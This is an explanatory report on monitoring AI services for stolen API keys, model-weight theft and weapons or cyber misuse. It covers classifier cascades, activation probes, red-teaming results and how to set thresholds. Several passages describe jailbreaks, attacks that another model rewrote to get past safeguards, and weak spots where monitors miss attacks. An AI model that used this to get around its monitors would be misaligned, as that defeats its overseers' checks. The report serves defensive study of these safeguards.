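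Cloudflare's system shows unusual accounts to an administrator, who investigates them. It doesn't block anyone or decide whether the user meant harm. Some users turn out to need only advice, such as a developer who pastes an entire codebase into every prompt. Lu and colleagues show how they chose the limits, but they don't report how many alerts came from stolen accounts, so readers can't work out the design's precision or recall from the published figures.

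### What gave real thieves away

According to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, the cloud security company Sysdig says it coined the term "LLMjacking" in 2024 for using stolen credentials to run someone else's AI models. Google published a report on the practice in November 2026. In Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy* (2026), a Polish article on the report, Google adviser Jamie Collier says his team saw only a few such incidents at the start of the year and now sees a whole criminal ecosystem.

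Unauthorised use can push spending far above an account's normal level. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services. In February 2026 someone used their key to run up $82,314 in roughly two days. That is nearly 7,000 times their usual daily cost, so almost any statistical test would have flagged it within the first hour. One of the developers argued that cloud providers should pause or confirm charges when spending is this abnormal. Google replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials.

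Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated cases in which thieves added exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes. The charges came to nearly $1 million before the victims found and stopped the theft. Charges can grow this large partly because many providers bill at the end of a cycle and don't cap use by default, so customers who rely on the invoice find out late. Unit 42 recommends alerts for drastic changes from a baseline of use.

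Changes to an account's settings can give an earlier warning than the bill. Help Net Security reports that in several cases attackers turned on AI services that were off in the victim's account. Other attackers created backdoor accounts, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. According to Unit 42, attackers who take over a developer's account can also remove spending limits and disable alerts and logs. Each of these actions is a single event that an administrator can check against a list of approved changes. Alerts for these events have to be sent somewhere the stolen account can't switch them off.

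Investigators can turn what they learn into signatures. Unit 42 published the internet addresses behind some of the thefts and the label that the thieves' software attached to its requests. The label is weak evidence by itself because it begins with the default name for programs written in the language Go, and many harmless programs use that name. A request from one of the listed addresses is more suspicious, at least until the thieves switch to another address.

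The theft from METR was also large, averaging almost $29,000 a day. METR (2026) explains that staff were used to seeing strange errors and rate-limit messages, many of them unrelated to high use, when testing unreleased models, so an error rate that would have alarmed another customer was normal there. The theft ended after staff realised that the increase in use did not come from their tests. They traced it to a researcher's personal cloud server, where a faulty app had left an AI agent open to the internet and the attacker had asked the agent for its key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, started monitoring for unusual use of its keys and worked to remove uninformative alerts.

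An AI developer can also miss a stolen key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, whose work helps train models, exploited a flaw to obtain an Anthropic API key. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks until April 2026, when Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip rather than from a pattern in its logs. Anthropic then contained the access within 90 minutes.

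In most of these cases the theft was large enough for a simple test to find, but nobody had set up an alert, or the alert couldn't be told apart from the customer's usual noise. These cases are probably not typical of theft overall, because people find large thefts from the bill, while a thief who takes a little each day may never appear in a report.

### Unusual is not the same as malicious

The computer security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised a more basic objection in their 2010 paper "Outside the Closed World". They wanted to explain why so few organisations used machine learning to find intrusions, despite years of academic work on it. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising more of what it has already seen. A spam filter, for instance, learns from examples of both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector often learns only from normal activity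 and then has to treat everything unfamiliar as suspect. This works only if the training data cover nearly everything normal, and real network traffic is too varied for that.

Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between what the detector reports, which is that activity is unusual, and what the operator needs to know, which is whether it is an attack. Someone has to investigate to find out, and this is a lot of work when most alerts are harmless. They advised people to aim anomaly detection at a narrow, well-understood threat and to work out in advance what an alert would mean.

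Suppose the key in the earlier example belongs to a shop's chatbot, and a successful new product raises the chatbot's use from 400,000 to 900,000 tokens a day. The robust z-score is 6.7, the same as it was for the thief. The cumulative sum also raises an alarm on the first day and keeps doing so until someone updates the baseline. Sommer and Paxson's objection therefore holds for AI services when detection relies on volume alone.

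During the launch, the chatbot probably still runs on the same servers, calls the same model and starts each request with the same instructions. A thief who resells the key is likely to change at least one of these. The shop can also tell whoever reviews the alerts when the launch will happen. Switching off the alerts for launch week could let a theft go unnoticed, so it would be safer to raise the expected volume and keep the checks on location and model.

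A new coding agent is harder to tell from theft. A developer might set one up on a rented server and leave it working overnight. It reads thousands of files, calls the most expensive model and resends failed requests, so volume, cost, hour, location, model and error rate all change on the same day. An isolation forest could easily rate this harmless activity as more anomalous than a real theft, and the extra features that helped with the launch make this false alarm more convincing.

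The company needs a record of who started the agent. If every agent has its own registered key, its activity doesn't distort the developer's baseline, and a reviewer can see who approved it. A new key has no history, so the company has to begin with a spending cap or a comparison with similar agents. An intruder can also create a new key, but it won't match an approved request unless the intruder can forge the approval too. Cloudflare is working on sorting prompts into categories such as coding and writing, which could help with the same problem because a jump in coding costs is less surprising from an engineer than from an account that has never been used for code.

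The objection is especially strong now because many companies don't yet have a settled pattern of use. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, considers this the best time for hackers to get into corporate accounts unnoticed, since businesses are only beginning to work out how much AI they will use (LB.ua, 2026, reporting on a Financial Times interview).

Still, credential theft suits anomaly detection better than much of the network traffic Sommer and Paxson had in mind. The threat is narrow, and the key's owner can often settle an alert by confirming whether the activity was theirs. This takes a few minutes of an employee's time, while the theft could cost more than $100,000 a day. It therefore makes sense to alert a person before blocking the key, unless spending is so high that waiting for an answer would cost more than interrupting the service.

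### Watching for theft of the model itself

An intruder who gains enough access to a developer's systems could copy the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. With the weights and enough computing power, the intruder could run the model on other computers, where the developer can't monitor requests or ban accounts. The developer therefore has to detect or stop the copying itself.

The size of the weights makes their theft easier to spot. Roy Rinberg and colleagues explain the principle behind upload limits, which Anthropic has adopted. Weights are very large and text answers are small, so a cap on outgoing data slows a theft while leaving room for normal service. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, customers' answers total one terabyte a day, and the developer caps outgoing data at 1.2 terabytes a day. An intruder who used only the spare capacity would need five days,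 and traffic would stay at the cap throughout. An intruder who used the entire allowance could finish in less than a day, but customers would stop receiving answers and staff would surely notice.

The cap is less effective against a slow copy. An intruder who copied 10 gigabytes a day, or 1% of normal traffic, would need 100 days but would never come near the limit. The cumulative sum could in principle reveal the excess, but customers' demand varies by much more than 1% from day to day. The developer would be more likely to detect the copying if it measured each machine's traffic separately. There is little reason for data to leave a machine that stores weights and doesn't answer customers, so even a small transfer from it would stand out.

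Outbound limits were among the protections in Anthropic's earlier report on its AI Safety Level 3 measures, the company's standard for more dangerous models. They remain among the ten controls listed in its August 2026 risk report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* on ai.rud.is (2026). The list also includes two-person approval for access to weights, a ban on unapproved software, hourly login checks for privileged cloud accounts, and central monitoring with anomaly detection. Requiring a second approver makes it harder to reach the weights with one stolen login, and the outbound limits give the monitoring team time to act if someone does reach them.

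The public version of the report leaves out caveats on six of the ten controls and doesn't identify which six, so outsiders can't judge how tight the outbound limits are. Anthropic designed the protections against criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, and says no frontier developer can currently stop them. According to ai.rud.is, the company is also concerned that the incentive to steal weights will grow as customer checks and other defences make it more expensive to misuse the model through ordinary accounts.

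## How are conversations checked while the model is answering?

Usage figures can expose a stolen key, but someone who wants help with a chemical weapon may use no more tokens than a student doing chemistry homework. To tell the two apart, a monitor has to read the conversation, ideally while the model is still answering.

### From request to interrupted answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and most applications stream it, which means they show the words as the model produces them. A typical real-time check works like this:

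1. The provider's system passes the request to a classifier before the model starts to answer.
2. The classifier returns a score for how likely the content is to be harmful.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the system refuses the request or sends it to a less capable model.
4. Otherwise the model begins its answer, and the classifier updates the score as new tokens arrive.
5. If the score crosses the threshold partway through, the system stops sending text to the user.

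The request often contains more than the user typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A user can therefore trigger a check with a document they haven't read closely.

Checking the answer as well as the request is useful because a vague question can lead to a dangerous answer, and an alarming one may not. But the system can't take back words already on the user's screen. If the model is operating other software, stopping the text doesn't undo the actions it has already taken.

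When a fast check flags an answer, the system can also pause it while a slower, more accurate check runs, then either resume or end it. If the alert was false, the user only notices a delay. The fast check can therefore have a lower threshold than if every alert ended the conversation.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described a system that Anthropic built mainly to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were particularly concerned about universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and a universal one works for most questions in a field. Someone without expertise would probably need many detailed answers to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less dangerous.

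The classifiers start from a "constitution", a written list of rules for what to allow and block. The chemical weapons version allows explanations of high-school chemistry but blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. Without the harmless categories, a classifier could learn to block anything that mentions chemistry.

Anthropic then used the rules to produce training examples. A language model without the usual safety training wrote requests and answers for each category, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. Software translated and rephrased the examples to add variety, and a model generated new jailbreak attempts. Anthropic also added harmless material from contractors. To cover a new danger, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for enough real misuse to learn from.

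They trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier judges the whole request before the model answers. The output classifier reads only the answer and, after each token, predicts whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. During training, its prediction gradually shifts from the score at the current token to the highest score so far:

p_t = max(s_1, s_2, …, s_t)

Here s_t is the score at token t. If the first four scores are 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the running maximum is 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would stop at the second token, even though the later scores are lower. Training on the maximum prepares the classifier for this stopping rule, under which a single mistakenly high score is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

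Anthropic's best-known results come from two versions of the system. Human testers attacked one of these, an early prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, no one reported a jailbreak that made the model answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One seemed to, but this was because a fault let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have offered it to customers.

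The improved version used a smaller model and covered chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it caused 19 extra refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In automated tests, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%. The human testers had not attacked this version, so their 3,000 hours of testing provide little evidence of how well it resists jailbreaks. The false positive rate was higher, at about 1.74%, when Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon.

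### Reading the question and answer together

A classifier that reads only the answer may not be able to tell whether an instruction such as "heat it for another ten minutes" comes from a recipe or a weapons manual. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit this weakness, and replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the request first, then scores the answer in small batches, taking the request into account.

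This made the system harder to break but about 50% more expensive than its predecessor. To cut the cost, the researchers built a cascade, in which a cheap monitor screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a costlier one. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share r of exchanges reaches the second, the average cost is

c₁ + r × c₂

In the first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The average was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second-stage classifier on all traffic. The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from newer models and better engineering. Updating the second-stage classifier alone cut compute by a factor of three.

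Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because its alerts lead to another check, and the user may never notice. The second stage then removes most of them, which raises precision. It can't catch misuse that the first stage missed, so Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from its own tests.

Even so, the lightweight classifier used about 77% of the cascade's compute because it had to process everything. Greatly reducing the system's compute use required a different kind of first stage.

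### Activation probes

As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The model computes them anyway, so the probe adds very little work. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

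The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = w · a_t + b

Here, a_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A positive z_t suggests harm. Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer of the model because using fewer layers made it less accurate.

A score for one token is noisy, so in training the researchers averaged each score with the 15 before it. Suppose one harmless token scores 8 and the other 15 in the window score −2. The average is about −1.4, and the probe raises no alarm. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of harm. A harmful passage usually lasts more than a word or two, so averaging removes isolated spikes without hiding the passage. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. The live system uses a moving average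 that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

Training the probe is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. For example, two conversations might open with the same harmless questions about laboratory equipment before one of them turns to making a poison. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score for the shared opening, because half of the conversations that begin this way are labelled harmful.

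Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting each token's training error in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. A token with an average of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. The probe can rate the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless without much penalty, as long as it rates the harmful part as harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a very large weight, so training corrects it strongly.

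The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. It did almost as well as a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. The combined score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier.

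Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

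Anthropic's 40-fold reduction in computing is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with separate input and output classifiers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% extra computing when it protects Claude Opus 4, which is low enough to check every conversation.

The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the system scored real requests without acting on the results. About one request in 2,000 would have led to a refusal. Some of those requests may have been real misuse, so the false positive rate could be slightly lower.

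Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but that compares a month of live traffic with an earlier test on 5,000 conversations under different rules. The researchers' version of the original design refused 0.073% of live requests, which would make the drop closer to a third. The two designs in the middle of the table are cheaper to build and refused fewer requests than the final one, so the clearest gain from adding the probe is in cost.

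### What the red-teaming established

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions about weapons. They could earn up to $35,000 for techniques that worked. The company counted a weakness as serious if one technique got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers found one such technique after 30 hours of work, but none that got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

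This is good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard for the participants to find, but it doesn't establish that none exists. Paid testers also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some. Those experts needed considerable effort and automated tools, but a determined criminal group or a government might be able to do the same.

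The results are also weaker evidence that the final system is more robust than the earlier designs. At the rate testers found weaknesses in the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 weaknesses on average. If each attempt had the same small chance of success, testers would find one or none about half the time even if the probe had made no difference. At the rate for the original design, they would find 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The campaigns also used somewhat different questions and payments, which makes their rates harder to compare.

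The tests covered weapons questions that Anthropic chose in advance, so they didn't measure how well the same design would detect fraud or hacking. A classifier that judges one exchange also can't find a plan spread over many accounts, because finding one requires a monitor with memory.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google faced a different problem because Gemini can accept prompts of about a million tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, including requests buried in large collections of code. The probes read only the user's side of the exchange.

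A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so it can miss a short harmful request in a long one. If 1,000 harmful tokens score 5 and the other 899,000 score −2, the average is about −1.99. Using the highest-scoring token instead would catch the request, but a harmless prompt of that length has so many tokens that one may score high by accident. Google compromised by averaging over 10 tokens at a time and taking the highest average, much as Anthropic smooths its scores over 16 tokens.

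| Method | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Google trained all the probes in the table on short prompts. Also training the probe with learned weights on long prompts reduced its misses from 87.9% to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute. Combining the scores in a better way achieved most of that improvement without the extra compute.

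Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but unlike Anthropic's, it has two thresholds. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Only the uncertain prompts in between go to a full language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The researchers also report that a cascade could do better than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

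The overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. That makes sense for a service where almost every request is harmless, but a monitor with a low overall error can still miss many attacks. The chosen probe had an overall error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash, but it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, while Flash missed 14%.

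The researchers also tested attacks that another AI model had rewritten to get past safeguards. The probe missed 42% of these and Flash missed 21%. On a collection of older, publicly known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily control a model's internal activations. Google's results support this for familiar attacks but not for the rewritten ones. Google tested a different model in a different field, so its results don't contradict Anthropic's own tests, but they suggest a company shouldn't rely on a probe alone.

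Google has added probes to the public versions of Gemini to detect cyberattack requests. The error rates above come from test sets, so they do not show how often the live probes are wrong.

### OpenAI's pause and two-stage check

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers in July 2026 with two of its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. OpenAI uses them to pause an answer when the model's activations suggest that harmful content may be coming. A separate check then determines whether the content is harmful, and the system blocks or resumes the answer. OpenAI uses the pause only for higher-risk cases. It trains the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

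All three models also have a two-stage monitor for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity:

1. A fast classifier decides whether the conversation concerns one of these subjects.
2. If it does, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained for the purpose compares the content with a detailed list of threats and blocks answers in the high-risk categories.

Suppose a student asks how a vaccine works. OpenAI's first stage should recognise the topic as biology and pass the conversation to the reasoning model, which should then allow the answer. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs of harm or a jailbreak from the start. OpenAI's first-stage task is simpler, because a subject is usually easier to recognise than an intention, but it sends many harmless conversations about biology and security to the second stage, which uses more computing power.

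OpenAI measured the recall of the complete monitor:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Checking the generated answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

These figures come from a test set that OpenAI deliberately made difficult. It contains borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that the company's investigators wanted the system to catch, and artificial examples of misuse that had not appeared in real use. The share of real cyber misuse attempts that the monitor catches could therefore be higher or lower than its overall recall of 80.6% on this test, depending on how closely real attempts resemble the test cases. OpenAI gives no false positive rate with these results.

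The table suggests that combining the two checks helps less in cybersecurity than in biology. If a case counts as caught when either check flags it, the answer check caught fewer than a quarter of the cybersecurity cases that the prompt check missed, compared with more than half in biology. One possible reason is that cyberattack code often looks like ordinary security work in both the question and the answer.

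OpenAI also tested what the safeguards add to the model's own refusals. It ran the best universal jailbreak from its automated searches on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The model completed 83% of the tasks with blocking off, 10% with blocking on, and none after further fixes. But the last result only covers an attack that OpenAI already knew about.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found new universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, often within hours. Its testers had advantages that ordinary attackers would not have, including the exact wording of the rules and access to the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI worked to fix the reported weaknesses, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

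The design changed little with the GPT-6 models in September 2026. OpenAI kept the same misuse monitor for GPT-6 Astra, and gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the safeguards it had used for their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Astra also has a new monitor for actions the user did not ask for, which is a separate problem from misuse by people. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the misuse monitors now use more context for users the company regards as high risk.

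Most of the improvement in Astra's resistance to jailbreaks came from training the model itself. In OpenAI's tests without the external safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested the model and safeguards together. The combined system refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

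### What happens to a blocked request

The harm done by a false alarm depends partly on what the user gets when a request is blocked. Anthropic often switches the user to a less capable model. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a cybersecurity classifier blocked a request to Claude Fable 5, the system told the user and sent the request to the older Opus 4.8. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, also from Anthropic, describes a similar switch to Opus 5 for biology. Switching models keeps the stronger model's dangerous abilities from someone planning an attack, and may still give a researcher with a harmless question a useful answer.

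Having this fallback makes it easier to choose a low threshold. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". The idea is that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier will often elicit only harmless answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports Anthropic's estimate that the fallback affected fewer than 5% of sessions. This can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, which is a share of requests rather than sessions. But it shows that a system covering everyday subjects such as programming may interrupt people much more often than one that covers only weapons.

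OpenAI lets users retry a blocked GPT-5.6 prompt on a less capable model. It also warns that Astra's checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Interrupting a long-running task can be more disruptive than refusing a question, because an agent may already have worked for hours.

A change to a classifier can quickly affect how often it interrupts harmless work. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had found in its own tests that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, so programmers were interrupted more often to prevent Fable 5 from doing something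 that other models could already do.

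## How should a service trade false alarms against missed misuse?

Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers would have refused about 0.05% of live requests. Whether that is low enough depends on how rare misuse is. When nearly every conversation is harmless, false alarms on a tiny share of the harmless ones can still far outnumber the cases of misuse.

### From a false positive rate to precision

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the precision of a monitor's alerts. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. In a large set of conversations, a share b × r is misuse that the monitor flags, and a share (1 − b) × f is harmless conversation that it flags by mistake. Precision is the flagged misuse divided by everything flagged:

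precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a service handles a million conversations and 10 of them are misuse. A monitor with a recall of 90% flags 9 of the 10. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, it also flags about 500 of the 999,990 harmless conversations. Only 9 of its roughly 509 alerts are correct, so its precision is under 2%.

Better recall would barely raise precision, which would still be just under 2% if the monitor caught all 10 cases. For half the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of about 55, to roughly one in 111,000.

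The alerts are still informative, because each one raises the chance that a conversation is misuse from one in 100,000 to about one in 57. That justifies a closer look, but it would be a poor reason to close someone's account.

Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied this reasoning to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. Even a detector that flagged every intrusion record would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be correct. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alerts would be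 correct.

Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's effectiveness depends more on how well it suppresses false alarms than on how well it recognises attacks. He found that in published tests, several detectors, including all the anomaly detectors, had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high to meet his requirement. The best signature detectors came close to meeting it, although he doubted that the tests had included enough unfamiliar but harmless traffic. He assumed the intrusion rate, and a network under heavier attack could tolerate a worse detector. But the argument fits AI services well, because they handle enormous numbers of conversations and the most dangerous kinds of misuse are probably very rare.

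### Adding a second check

A service can raise precision by checking the flagged conversations again. Suppose a second monitor checks the 509 alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 8 true alerts and 5 false ones, so precision rises from under 2% to about 62%. Recall falls from 90% to 81%, because the second monitor discards one true alert in ten.

This only works if the two monitors make different mistakes. If the service ran the same classifier twice, it would flag the same 509 conversations and precision would not change. Partial overlap in their mistakes also reduces the benefit. Suppose 50 of the 500 false alerts come from virology lecturers whose questions both monitors wrongly flag, and the new monitor removes 99% of the other 450. About 55 false alerts remain alongside the 8 true ones, so precision is only 13%.

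A developer can easily miss this problem in testing. A monitor that flags 1% of ordinary conversations may flag a much larger share of the harmless conversations that another monitor has already flagged, since those are harder to classify. The developer therefore needs to measure the monitor's false positive rate on the kind of alerts it will receive.

Monitors can also miss the same misuse. OpenAI's cybersecurity checks on the prompt and the answer together caught 80.6% of test cases, hardly more than the answer check alone. Assuming a flag from either check is enough, they would have caught about 95% if their misses were unrelated, so they seem to have mostly missed the same cases. In biology, OpenAI tries to reduce this overlap by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers. It can also help if the checks use different evidence, such as the account's history in one and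 the text in another.

### What each mistake costs

Where a service should set its threshold depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do, as well as on precision. A 2% chance of misuse might be too low to justify interrupting someone over spam, but far too high to ignore if the subject is a biological weapon.

Let p be the probability that a conversation is misuse, given everything the monitor has seen. Flagging it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of one false alarm. Passing it risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of one miss. Flagging is cheaper when

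p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds of misuse. By Bayes' rule, these equal the odds before the monitor saw anything, b / (1 − b), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the conversation is misuse, divided by the probability of seeing it if the conversation is harmless. A phrase that appears in 20% of misuse and 2% of harmless conversations has a likelihood ratio of 10. Putting these together, a service should flag when

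likelihood ratio > ((1 − b) / b) × (F / M)

Rarer misuse raises the bar, as do costlier false alarms. Costlier misses lower it. The figures below are invented, but they show how far apart the results can be:

| | Spam | Mass-casualty weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate among relevant requests | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cost of a false alarm | $1 | $10 |
| Cost of a miss | $2 | $10 million |
| Flag when the likelihood ratio exceeds | 49.5 | 1 |

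The $10 million figure is based on an assumed one in 1,000 chance that one missed answer leads to an attack that does $10 billion of damage.

Suppose a request in each column has a likelihood ratio of 10. The spam request has about a 9% chance of being misuse. The expected cost is 18 cents for passing it and 91 cents for flagging it, so the service should let it through. The weapons request has only a one in 100,000 chance of being misuse, but the expected cost is $100 for passing it and $10 for flagging it. The service should block it, even though the spam request is roughly 9,000 times more likely to be misuse.

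A service needs a separate threshold for each kind of harm. A shared threshold of 49.5 would let the weapons request through. A shared threshold of 1 would flag any marketing email that looked even slightly more like spam than average, and most of those emails come from honest businesses.

The rule depends on the cost of a miss, which is often little better than a guess. If a missed answer had a one in a million chance of leading to the attack, the cost of a miss would fall to $10,000 and the required likelihood ratio would rise from 1 to 1,000. Two careful people's estimates could easily differ by that much. The cost of a miss should include only the harm that blocking would prevent, which is small if the user can get the same answer from a textbook or another model.

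How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the service does next. Sending a conversation to another automated check costs a fraction of a cent, so the threshold for doing that can be very low. Wrongly refusing an answer does more harm, and wrongly suspending a company does far more. One monitor can therefore have several thresholds, each for a different response.

A service can also wait for more evidence when a false alarm would have serious consequences and the suspected misuse wouldn't do immediate harm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every alert is wasteful when intruders are rare, but ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. Waiting makes little sense for a request whose answer could do serious harm by itself.

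### Choosing a point on the curve

A monitor that produces a score can operate at any threshold. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A monitor that guesses at random follows the diagonal between these two points, so a useful monitor must stay above it.

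The slope of the curve at any point is the likelihood ratio of a case that scores exactly at that threshold, which connects the curve to the cost rule. In the spam example, the service should keep lowering its threshold as long as each extra 0.01 percentage points of false positives adds at least half a percentage point of recall. When misuse is rare and misses are not extremely harmful, the best point is close to the left edge, where the curve is steepest.

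Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it. This area equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and also the probability that a randomly chosen case of misuse scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. But a service with a million conversations would get 10,000 false alerts at a false positive rate of just 1%. If that is too many, 99% of the range being averaged covers settings the service would never use.

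Two hypothetical monitors show how misleading this can be. A topic monitor places all 10 cases of misuse among the 1% of conversations that concern dangerous pathogens, but can't separate them from the harmless conversations in that group. A signature monitor identifies 8 of the 10 with certainty and ranks everything else at random.

| | Topic monitor | Signature monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.995 | 0.90 |
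| Misuse caught with 1,000 false alerts | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Misuse caught with no false alerts | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The topic monitor could work well as the first stage of a cascade, but it is nearly useless on its own despite having the better average. Developers comparing monitors should therefore report recall at a false positive rate the service can handle.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose

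When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it gave Sol, the most capable of the three models, safeguards that block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI called this a more conservative approach and accepted that it would inconvenience harmless users, so it offered them an easy way to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. It planned to start strictly and reduce the inconvenience as it learned from real use.

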